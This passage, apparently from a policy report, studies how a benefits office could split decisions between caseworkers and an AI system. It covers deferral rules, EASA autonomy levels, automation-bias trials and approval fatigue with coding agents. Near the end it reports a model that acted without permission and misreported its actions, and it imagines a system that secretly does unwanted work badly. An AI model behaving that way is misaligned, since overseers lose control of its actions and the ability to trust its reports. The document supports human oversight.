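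Johnson's team used the method for its entry in a 2013 contest in which people operated simulated disaster robots, and finished first. One contest can't show how much of that result came from the method and how much from the team's skill. The ratings also depend on the team's judgement, so the analysis shows which arrangements are possible, but not which would get the most applications right.

### Sending each case to the better judge

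A deferral rule addresses accuracy directly. It sends each case to whichever party has the lower expected error on that case. Let *x* stand for everything the office knows about an application before anyone decides it, *h(x)* for the chance that a caseworker would get it wrong, and *m(x)* for the chance that the system would. The rule sends the application to the caseworker when

*h(x)* < *m(x)*

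and to the system otherwise. If some errors do more harm than others, the office replaces each chance of error with the expected harm. If a caseworker's time is scarce, it adds the cost of that time to her side.

The deferral rule differs from the common practice of passing a case to a person whenever the system's confidence is low. Suppose the system has a 60 per cent chance of being right about an application and a caseworker has a 50 per cent chance. An office that passes on every case where the system's confidence is below 70 per cent would send this one to the caseworker, making a right answer less likely. Under the deferral rule, the system would keep it.

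David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel showed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) how to train a model that accounts for a human decision-maker's errors when it learns which cases to pass to that person. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag introduced a training method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that finds the best possible deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

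Suppose the benefits office sorts its 1,000 weekly applications into three invented groups, which keep the totals of 800 and 900.

| Type of application | Files | Caseworkers right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular wages, complete documents | 700 | 588 | 679 |
| Irregular income | 200 | 140 | 166 |
| Dispute over who lives in the household | 100 | 72 | 55 |

If the system decides the first two groups and caseworkers decide the third, the office gets 679 + 166 + 72 = 917 right. This division achieves synergy without anyone having to catch the system's errors by checking its answers. The caseworkers would also have far more time for each disputed household than when they decided all 1,000 applications, so they might get more than 72 right.

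To build such a rule, the office needs three things for each file in a large sample: what it knew at the outset, the right answer, and what a caseworker decided without seeing the system's answer. Most offices have the first. An audit of overlapping errors supplies the other two, but unaided decisions become scarce once caseworkers start working with the system, so the office has to collect enough of them beforehand or keep setting aside files for caseworkers to decide without it. Caseworkers may also perform differently under the rule than they did in the sample, because they would get only the hard files instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones. They might do better with the extra time or worse from fatigue.

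### Who should assess a case first

An office can also have a person and an AI system assess the same case, but it then has to choose the order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Either a customised version of GPT gave its opinion first or the clinician did. In both arrangements, the AI then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each view.

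Clinicians scored 85 per cent on average when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. The estimated gains were 9.8 and 6.8 percentage points. The two orders did not differ significantly, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone, which scored 90 per cent. The trial therefore shows augmentation without synergy. It can't settle which order is better, because a real difference of three points would be hard to detect with 70 people. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the summary, since both groups had one.

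Because the two orders differ so little in accuracy, the office can choose between them on other grounds. If the caseworker goes first, the office gets a record of her unaided judgement, which it needs to build and update a deferral rule. But she has to assess every file from scratch, which uses up most of the time the system was supposed to save.

### Partnership as a regulatory category

Aviation has come closest to writing partnership into regulation. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its scheme in a concept paper, which offers guidance for companies seeking approval of systems based on machine learning. The scheme starts from the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues and adds a measure of authority, defined as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

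| EASA level | What the system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the person to choose | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, and a person can step in after an alert | Limited |
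| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | Not applicable |

A Level 1A system might sort incoming information or make predictions from it. A Level 1B system might suggest a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change. A Level 2A system might land the aircraft automatically while the pilot can still abort the landing. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the one human pilot and discusses them in ordinary language. At Level 3A, one operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end a drone's flight after an alert.

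EASA groups Levels 2A (cooperation) and 2B (collaboration) as "human-AI teaming". In cooperation, the system helps the person achieve her own goal. Tasks are divided in advance, the system gives feedback on what it is doing, and the two need not share a picture of the situation. In collaboration, the person and the system work towards a shared goal. They need a common picture of the situation and can change their strategy and swap tasks as they go, so communication becomes essential.

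The "allocation scheme" is the full range of tasks that either party could take on, and the "allocation pattern" is who has which task at a given moment. The scheme is fixed in both cooperation and collaboration. The pattern is set in advance in cooperation, but in collaboration it can change during the work. For example, during a descent the system might manage speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. A task can pass from one to the other, but EASA does not allow both to hold it at once.

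That rule makes sense for throttles, where two operators could work against each other. It fits a diagnosis or a benefit decision less well, because two independent answers to the same question can be more useful than one. An office that borrows EASA's scheme should therefore treat giving a first opinion and making the final decision as separate tasks.

The demands on the developer grow with the level. At every level the developer has to identify the users, their roles and their expected expertise, and describe how the users and the system will share the work, including what happens when the system performs badly. The developer also has to assess safety, security and ethics. At Level 2A the system has to give feedback early enough for the person to check or veto what it does.

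EASA wrote most of its teaming objectives for Level 2B. A Level 2B system has to maintain its own representation of the situation, a term EASA chose "to avoid personification of AI", and help keep the pilot's understanding of it up to date. If the pilot's plan looks poor, the system should propose a better one, give reasons and respond properly if the pilot rejects it. It should also diagnose its own faults, alert the pilot to a bad decision made in a hurry, and accept changes in who does what. These are among the few official requirements an inspector could use to tell a working partnership from a tool that is only called a partner.

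The scheme is also weak at Level 2B, where the person's authority falls from full to partial, yet EASA holds that she "consistently remains accountable" throughout Level 2. EASA expects accountability to need rethinking only at Level 3, where the system has full authority to decide and act. A pilot could therefore be held accountable for a decision that the virtual co-pilot made partly on its own.

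EASA rates a whole system by the highest level it can reach, and tells developers to choose the higher level when in doubt. This stops a company from describing a largely autonomous product by its least autonomous feature. The rating is separate from criticality, since even a Level 1A system could be critical to safety if pilots depended on its information. It also doesn't measure accuracy, so a system can meet the definition of collaboration even if the person and the system together do worse than the system would alone.

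### From concept paper to rules

The scheme is not yet binding. EASA published its first formal proposal, a response to the EU AI Act, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal was meant to prepare for requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teaming. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explained that it would classify systems by their authority, limit how critical they could be at first, and forbid them to keep learning while in service. The ban on learning helps keep the division of labour stable, because pilots fly with the same system they trained with until someone approves an update.

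Pilots' organisations objected to the middle of the scale. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that might seem to grant AI systems operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical. A month after the proposal appeared, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), from the association and the international pilots' federation, took the same position and called for people to keep full control and accountability in all operations. Level 1 is compatible with that, and so is Level 2A if the pilot really does direct each decision. Level 2B is not, because by definition it gives the person only partial authority. The pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they have also identified the level at which the AI system becomes a partner in the literal sense, sharing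 authority with the person.

On 3 June 2026 EASA published a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, which covers Level 3. In announcing the draft, EASA (2026) described operations in which the person "may be either remotely present, or not present", and invited comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes two ways to oversee such systems. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, while under delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring instead of a person. Delegated oversight may turn out to be safe, but an office that adopted it could no longer claim human oversight of each case, because one automated system would be checking another.

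In September 2026, AVweb reported that comments on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The levels give companies detailed terms, backed by a regulator, that they can use for planning, but no airline is required to run a cockpit by them yet.

### An allocation for the benefits office

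The office can combine these methods, using interdependence analysis to find the subtasks and the help each party needs, and the deferral rule to choose who makes the final decision. With the invented figures above, the result might look like this.

| Subtask | Who does it | Who supports, and what they need |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the documents are complete | System | A caseworker calls applicants who can't supply one, and needs to know what is missing |
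| Read income from payslips and statements | System | A caseworker reads unclear pages, and needs the page beside the figure |
| Establish who lives in the household | Caseworker | The system gathers the evidence on both sides, including regular transfers |
| Calculate the amount | System | A caseworker checks unusual results, and needs the rule and the figures used |
| Award or refuse, household not in dispute | System | A caseworker can stop the decision, and needs the reasons before it takes effect |
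| Award or refuse, household in dispute | Caseworker | The system gives its view after she has recorded hers |
| Explain the decision and hear objections | Caseworker | The system retrieves the file and the reasons for the decision |

By analogy with EASA's scheme, the whole system would be Level 2A, because its highest function is to decide and act while a caseworker can still intervene in every decision. If it also moved files between itself and the staff during the day, it would be closer to Level 2B. If caseworkers heard about a decision only when an alarm went off, it would be Level 3A.

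The office also needs a label for each piece of work, since caseworkers handle files one at a time. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical engineering, distinguishes two arrangements that are easy to confuse. An authorised person either accepts or rejects the AI's output, or makes the judgement herself and uses AI material as labelled advice. Both arrangements require a named person and a record of her reasons and of what came from the AI. The disputed households in the benefits office belong under the second.

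Other methods assign some of the same tasks differently. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, a manager rates each task by how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on that type of task. A matrix then gives a default level of autonomy from tier 1 to tier 4, or marks the task "AI-restricted". Cases involving disputed households are poorly defined and errors in them would be serious, so they would be AI-restricted, which agrees with the table. An ordinary award or refusal is well defined, but it takes some effort to verify and has serious consequences, so the system would get only tier 1, even with an established record.

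The two methods disagree because none of the four ratings in *HAIF* measures how well people do the task. In the invented figures, the system is right on 97 per cent of the regular-wage files and caseworkers on 84 per cent, so giving these files to caseworkers out of caution would lead to more errors. But the matrix needs no large sample of unaided human decisions, and an office can fill it in within a day. It also has a sensible rule that an AI system starts as "unproven" on any type of task it has not done, however capable it is in general. The matrix is a reasonable place to start while the office collects data for a better method.

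An office may also decide, for legitimacy, that a person must make every refusal. Suppose the system would refuse 200 of the 700 regular-wage applications, and caseworkers decide those 200 afresh. If the system and the caseworkers are each as accurate on these files as on the rest of the group, the number of right decisions on them falls from 194 to 168. The office loses 26 right decisions, more than the 17 it gained from the deferral rule, and its total drops to 891.

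### Why the split won't stay fixed

Even a good table goes out of date, and its rows are too broad from the start. "Dispute over who lives in the household" is a single row, but the files in it vary. Suppose 40 of the 100 files include a recent tenancy agreement, and the system gets 34 of those right but only 21 of the other 60. Caseworkers get 72 per cent right in both sets. Giving the system the 40 files with an agreement would raise the office's expected total from 917 to about 922.

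But each finer division needs its own evidence. On the 40 files, the system leads by 13 percentage points, 85 per cent to 72. To have a good chance of telling a lead of that size from luck, the office would need roughly 150 such files that both parties had assessed, or nearly four weeks' worth, with a careful review of each. Splitting the files again, by language or type of tenancy, would lengthen the wait. Eventually the groups become so small that the office is guessing, and it has to stop dividing them even though it knows the cases within each group still differ.

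Then the provider releases a new model. Suppose it gets 75 of the 100 disputed households right, up from 55, and does as well as before on everything else. The system alone would now get 920 right, while the office's original split would still get 917. The split that improved results in March would make them slightly worse in April, even though neither the caseworkers nor the applicants had changed. A new model might also improve on average but get worse on one type of file, and an office that looked only at the total would miss this.

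The caseworkers change too. After a year of deciding only disputed households, they may be much better at those cases but out of practice at reading payslips. They could then no longer support the system on the second row of the interdependence analysis table, although that would still be their duty. An office can therefore specify an exact division of labour only for one model, one group of staff and one mix of applications. For anything longer-lasting, it has to specify how it will decide who does what, and keep the current table as the latest result of that procedure.

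## Giving the human overseer the information, time and controls to judge

The allocation for the benefits office gives caseworkers two duties. They decide the disputed households themselves. They also oversee the system's other decisions and can stop any of them before it takes effect. The system has already done most of the work on the decisions they oversee, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that oversight can be the harder duty.

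### Why checking can be harder than doing

Bainbridge, writing about process plants and aircraft, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes dealing with whatever goes wrong. To take over, the operator needs skills that fade without use and a feel for the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. An operator who only watches gets neither the practice nor the feel, yet she has to step in when the plant is behaving unusually and the task needs more skill than normal.

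Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. That limit may not apply to benefit files, which are more varied than a dial, but errors in them can be as rare as events on such a display. In the invented figures, the system gets 97 per cent of regular-wage applications right, so a caseworker checking them at nine minutes a file would encounter an error about once every 33 files, or every five hours.

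Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for a benefits office, where a file can wait while a caseworker reads the documents, and where some errors are easy to see once she looks. She doesn't need better judgement than the system to notice that a payslip shows £1,400 and the system has recorded £14,000. She would need better judgement, or at least different information, to see that the system is wrong about whether two people live as a couple. An office should expect oversight to catch the first kind of error more reliably than the second.

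### Four conditions an inspector can check

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs to reduce a system's risks. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The second is epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know which action would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which an exhausted person may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risks.

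The definitions are abstract, but an office can turn each into something that an inspector could verify.

| Condition | Check in the interface | Check in the job description or rota |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Override a test file and confirm that the letter and the payment both change | She can hold a payment without asking a manager |
| Epistemic access | Each figure opens the page it came from, and she can see documents the system did not use | She knows the benefit rules and has a stated minimum time per file |
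| Self-control | She can pause the queue, and no decision goes out because a timer ran down | The rota limits hours of continuous review and mixes in other work |
| Fitting intentions | Overriding takes no more effort than approving | Her pay and appraisal don't depend on how many files she approves |

The first check has to be a live test, because a button can do nothing when pressed. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" and include those whose use the workplace ignores by default. The housing clerk with twelve seconds for each name would pass this check because her control worked, but she would fail the next one.

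Sterz and colleagues derived the four conditions by argument rather than experiment. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much a given setting needs, so an office has to choose its own thresholds. An overseer who meets all four conditions can still be wrong. Doctors in the diagnostic studies described earlier had the scan in front of them and could change the diagnosis, yet many rejected correct advice. The conditions help show when blaming the overseer would be unfair, since Sterz and colleagues hold that nobody is morally responsible without the first three.

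### What wrong advice does to trained people

An overseer usually sees the system's answer before she has finished thinking, and the answer changes how she reads the evidence. Qazi and colleagues measured this effect in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

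Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 73.3 per cent for the second group and 84.9 per cent for the first. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases with flawed advice and in 90.5 per cent without.

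A sceptic can reply that bad advice from any source has this effect. A senior colleague or an outdated textbook could have misled the same doctors, and no group in the trial received the same errors from a person. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) gives this reply some support, reporting that human expertise influenced people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise did in Spatola's experiments. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the help that the other doctors got from right advice.

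The reply shows that the doctors may be no more prone to defer to machines than to people, but that doesn't make them better overseers. A colleague's mistake affects only the few files she advises on, while a system can repeat a mistake in every similar file, and the office relies on the caseworker to catch it.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per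 cent. The product was simulated and its error rate was high, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic, but staff in an office whose system has worked well for months will have built up the same kind of trust.

A warning about the particular case may reduce the problem. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three AI models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one worked. If the traffic-light signal did, the doctors had partly moved their trust from one model to three others. Those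 models only had to spot errors that researchers had planted, and they might do worse on mistakes they would make themselves.

### When explanations help

Most experiments have found that explaining a system's reasons makes people accept more of its advice, including some that is wrong, even though an overseer who can follow those reasons ought to be able to spot the bad ones.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its citations and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When their first answer was wrong and the system's was right, they adopted the system's answer in 76.9 per cent of cases where they judged that a citation supported it,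 compared with 34 per cent where they saw no support. But they resisted wrong advice in only 34.8 per cent of cases where they saw support, compared with 92 per cent where they saw none.

These are values for *a* and *b* in the earlier formula for the benefits office, where *a* is how often a caseworker yields to a correct answer and *b* is how often she holds out against a wrong one. If errors are independent, she would make 886 right decisions at the rates with apparent support and 855 at the rates without it. Citations therefore look helpful on balance, though the system alone would still get 900 right. The comparison is loose, because the doctors decided which citations were supportive, and the figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

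The type of explanation matters too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half the answers were right. People who saw only the answer accepted 61 per cent of the right answers and 53 per cent of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these rates to 75 and 58 per cent, and adding the model's full reasoning raised them to 76 and 55. With arguments both for and against the answer, the rates were 68 and 47 per cent. Only this format led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, compared with the answer alone. Each group had 25 people, so the differences on wrong answers could be due to chance.

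Showing people more of a system's workings can also mislead them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices in which some of the 240 participants were told what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI's overall advice more often, although it was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Disagreement between the conclusions didn't change people's behaviour. Written explanations improved participants' accuracy, but mainly because they followed the advice more, which helps when the advice is usually right.

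The best evidence on the other side comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find errors. However, the step-by-step diagnoses were right in 80 per cent of cases and the standard ones in 75 per cent, so some of the 7.2 points may reflect more accurate advice.

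Explanations seem to be useful, rather than merely persuasive, when they take little effort to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. When checking took much less effort, explanations did reduce overreliance. In the benefits office, a caseworker can easily check an income figure that links to the relevant line of a payslip, but checking a paragraph on why two people appear to be a couple would mean weighing all the evidence again. For those files, the office would do better to have the system set out the case for and against.

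### Agents that keep asking for permission

A system that judges applications gives the overseer one answer per file, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions on the same file, such as opening a bank record, writing to an employer or scheduling a payment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers design these agents in ways that weaken the person meant to oversee them.

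Mitchell and colleagues argue that the user has to do her own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and it asks for approval so often that she stops reading the requests too. Because she does less of the work herself, she also loses some of the skill she would need to spot a mistake. Developers may then make things worse by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training will favour such plans, and the next version will be harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop only as a possibility, and they support it with studies of related problems such as flattery by chatbots.

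The approval habit is better documented. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined the shortcuts that software developers use when they supervise coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of this line of work, experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes automated tests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the company's coding agent's requests for permission. Most requests are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per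 cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing most requests for permission with that checker, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Even so, a drop from 17 to 5 per cent is what Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue would predict. Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some users must have rejected plans because they changed their minds about what to build, but people seem to engage more with one substantial decision than with fifty small ones, so asking them to review plans may help prevent this fatigue.

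Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Developers would build the first three into their products, and deployers would provide the others.

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction before a decision | The overseer records her own view first, chooses whether to see the AI's answer, or says what evidence would change her mind |
| Choosing what needs review | Limits on what the agent may do alone, related actions grouped for one review, automatic checks where no judgement is needed |
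| Monitoring the review | Records of whether review time falls while approvals stay level, or whether she stops asking for evidence; seeded errors |
| Training | Regular work without AI, and practice in telling fluent output from correct output |
| Scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts on long jobs |
| Role design | Overseers who know the work, gain nothing from approving it and have no volume targets |

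Many of these ideas come from older research on automation, and nobody has tested the whole set on agents. Some have drawbacks. Monitoring how long a caseworker spends on each file is a form of surveillance, and a manager could use the data to hurry her. People also tend to dislike systems that force them to think first.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users may not learn to supervise agents the way they learned when to trust search engines. A search engine only offers results to read, while an agent asks its user to authorise actions, and agents are changing faster than users' habits. Better explanations and logs would help, they say, but would not eliminate fatigue in long sessions. They add that nobody has yet shown that well-behaved agents will make oversight unnecessary, and that users' ratings are a poor guide to good behaviour.

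Their proposals overlap with Anthropic's more than their paper's title suggests. Like Anthropic, they want automatic checks where no judgement is needed, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the benefits office, this means letting software screen the agent's routine steps against fixed limits and asking the caseworker for one decision on the whole file before any letter or payment goes out.

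### What fits into nine minutes

All of this takes time. If five caseworkers each have 30 hours a week for review, together they have 9,000 minutes, or nine minutes for each of the 1,000 applications. A single caseworker would have one minute and 48 seconds for each.

In one minute and 48 seconds she can confirm that the documents belong to the applicant, read the system's reasons and compare one or two figures with the pages they came from. She would catch the £14,000 payslip, but she can't reach her own answer to compare with the system's. If the documents are complete, in nine minutes she can add up the payslips, read a month of bank statements and apply the rule before she looks at the system's answer. She still can't phone an employer and wait for a reply, or settle who lives in a household. These are estimates for an invented office, and a real one should time its own staff on its own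 files.

Experiments with doctors suggest that nine minutes per case is enough time to think but doesn't guarantee that they will use advice well. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors took a median of about nine minutes per case, with or without a language model to consult. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Qazi and colleagues allowed doctors an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and wrong advice still misled them.

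An office can spend more time on some cases than others. With 150 hours, the caseworkers could spend 45 minutes on each of the 100 disputed households and 15 minutes on each of the 200 applications with irregular income. The remaining 25 hours would cover a 15-minute review of 100 of the 700 regular-wage files. The other 600 decisions would go out without a caseworker reading them, and about 18 of those would be wrong. This is probably a better use of the time than nine minutes for everyone, but the office could no longer promise that a person checks every decision. With only one caseworker the choice is harder, since 18 minutes for each disputed household would take her whole week.

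Giving the caseworker a second AI system to help her review may save her less work than expected. Software teams already have large amounts of AI-written code to review, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling the extra code. Among developers who dealt with AI-generated review comments, 89 per cent checked whether the comments were valid, which is also review work.

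### The organisation around the overseer

A caseworker who has nine minutes to review a case may not use them if her manager praises whoever clears the most files. Spatola argues that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors make it reasonable for officials to rely on the system, until they are approving its outputs rather than reviewing them. In his research, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation, and those who had come to rely on them then missed even obvious errors. An office could therefore check a sample of decisions for accuracy instead of counting files per hour, at least for the people who oversee the system.

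General training in AI is not enough, since 20 hours of AI literacy did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at finding them later. The office could build its course around files that its own system got wrong.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professional judgement also develops through relationships with other professionals, with developers and with the people whom decisions affect. An AI answer that looks certain may stop a caseworker from asking a colleague, and over time she may become less willing to hear criticism. Banks draws on sociology and the study of organisations, and does not test the argument in an office that uses AI. If the argument is right, two inexpensive arrangements could help: a regular meeting about difficult files, and a way to report recurring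 errors to the provider so that caseworkers don't have to correct them one file at a time.

Caseworkers also need to be able to override a decision as easily as they approve it. Having to justify decisions can make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who must file a report after each override may let a bad decision stand if she doubts she can explain her objection. An office discourages disagreement if it requires a form to override a decision but only one click to approve it. It could instead ask for a one-line reason in both cases, or ask for reasons only on a random sample of files.

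The office should not reward overrides either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators ran it by hand at night when no managers were there. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies research on work design to oversight, suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though it can't stop someone with a conflicting interest. In the benefits office, satisfying work would mean letting overseers decide some applications from start to finish and telling them afterwards whether their overrides were right.

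### Paying for careful review

Most of these measures use up the time the system was supposed to save. Suppose an office decides 1,000 applications a week, and a caseworker without AI needs 15 minutes for each, or 250 hours in total. If the office keeps one caseworker for 30 hours, it saves 220 hours and gives her one minute and 48 seconds per file. If it keeps five, it saves 100 hours. It saves no time if someone has to reach an independent view on every file before seeing the system's answer.

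Agents raise the same conflict. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine their main selling point, which is that they work by themselves. A cheaper system or a better interface would ease the conflict, because a caseworker who can check a figure in ten seconds needs fewer hours. The conflict would remain in cases like the disputed households, where a caseworker has to make the decision again in order to check it.

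The benefits office can accept either smaller savings or that no person will examine some decisions. It can't count the 220 hours as savings and also tell applicants that a caseworker carefully reviews every claim. It should first set the review time for each type of file, then calculate the savings from the hours that remain.

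## What to require of the AI system

A caseworker with nine minutes for a file can use them well only if the system reports which pages it couldn't read and which figures are doubtful. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) works out what people need from a machine that shares their task by starting from how people work together. They agree to cooperate, can predict and direct one another, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share about the task.

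Klein and colleagues call this usually unspoken agreement the Basic Compact. Each party puts some short-term aims aside for the joint goal, repairs misunderstandings, and gives a signal before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, puts on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will no longer move predictably. A benefits system that skipped the bank statements without reporting it would break the Compact even if its decision was right, because the caseworker would still assume it had read them.

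Predictability can conflict with adaptability. Suppose the system learns that one caseworker always checks the rent, and stops flagging rent for her. The colleague who covers her holiday would then miss errors that the system used to flag. Klein and colleagues recommend keeping a machine directable through policies, explicit limits that people can change without rewriting the program. If the system made a run of errors on self-employed applicants, a manager could set a policy that same afternoon to stop it from deciding their claims.

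Klein and colleagues illustrate the need for signalling with ice on an aircraft's wing. The automation corrects for the uneven lift, so the crew notices nothing until the correction reaches its limit. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to handle. A machine should therefore signal before it reaches its limit, but Klein and colleagues admit that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. Signals also take time to resolve. If the benefits system flagged 300 files a week and each flag took five minutes, the flags would take up 25 of the office's 150 review hours.

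"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'" (2004) saw no automation on the horizon that could fully enter a Basic Compact, an agreement to work together toward shared goals, and it compared a future machine teammate to a young child or a novice. Current systems are far better at language and can explain clearly why a tenancy agreement looks doubtful. But the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether they report everything a caseworker needs to know.

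### Four duties an office can write down

The system's first duty is to stay within its delegated authority. The office lists the records the system may open, the actions it may take and the date each permission ends. If checking an ex-partner's bank account would settle a claim but the account is not on the list, the system may suggest checking it but must leave the decision to a caseworker. Klein and colleagues also wanted machines to help negotiate goals, which is compatible with this duty as long as the system only proposes changes to them.

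The system must also report obstacles and doubts through the interface the office built for its overseers. A useful report covers what the system could not do, what it assumed instead, and whether that could change the decision.

The AI system must be open about any refusal. Suppose a manager tells it to find grounds for rejecting as many claims as possible. If it declines in writing, the manager knows it won't do the work, and an auditor can later find the instruction. If it deliberately does the work badly without reporting that, the office gets unreliable decisions and has no record of why.

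Finally, the system must let people stop it. The office has to define what stopping means for half-finished work, such as a claim where the system has scheduled the payment but not sent the letter. A system that cancelled the payment by itself would be taking a new action after a caseworker had told it to stop. The safer course is to halt, list the finished and unfinished steps, and wait.

These duties can conflict with the aim of building a system that completes its tasks. OpenAI dropped a planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communicating its actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes acted without asking permission or misreported what it had done. OpenAI had been trying to stop models giving up on difficult tasks, and had to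 weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

### How two developers state these duties

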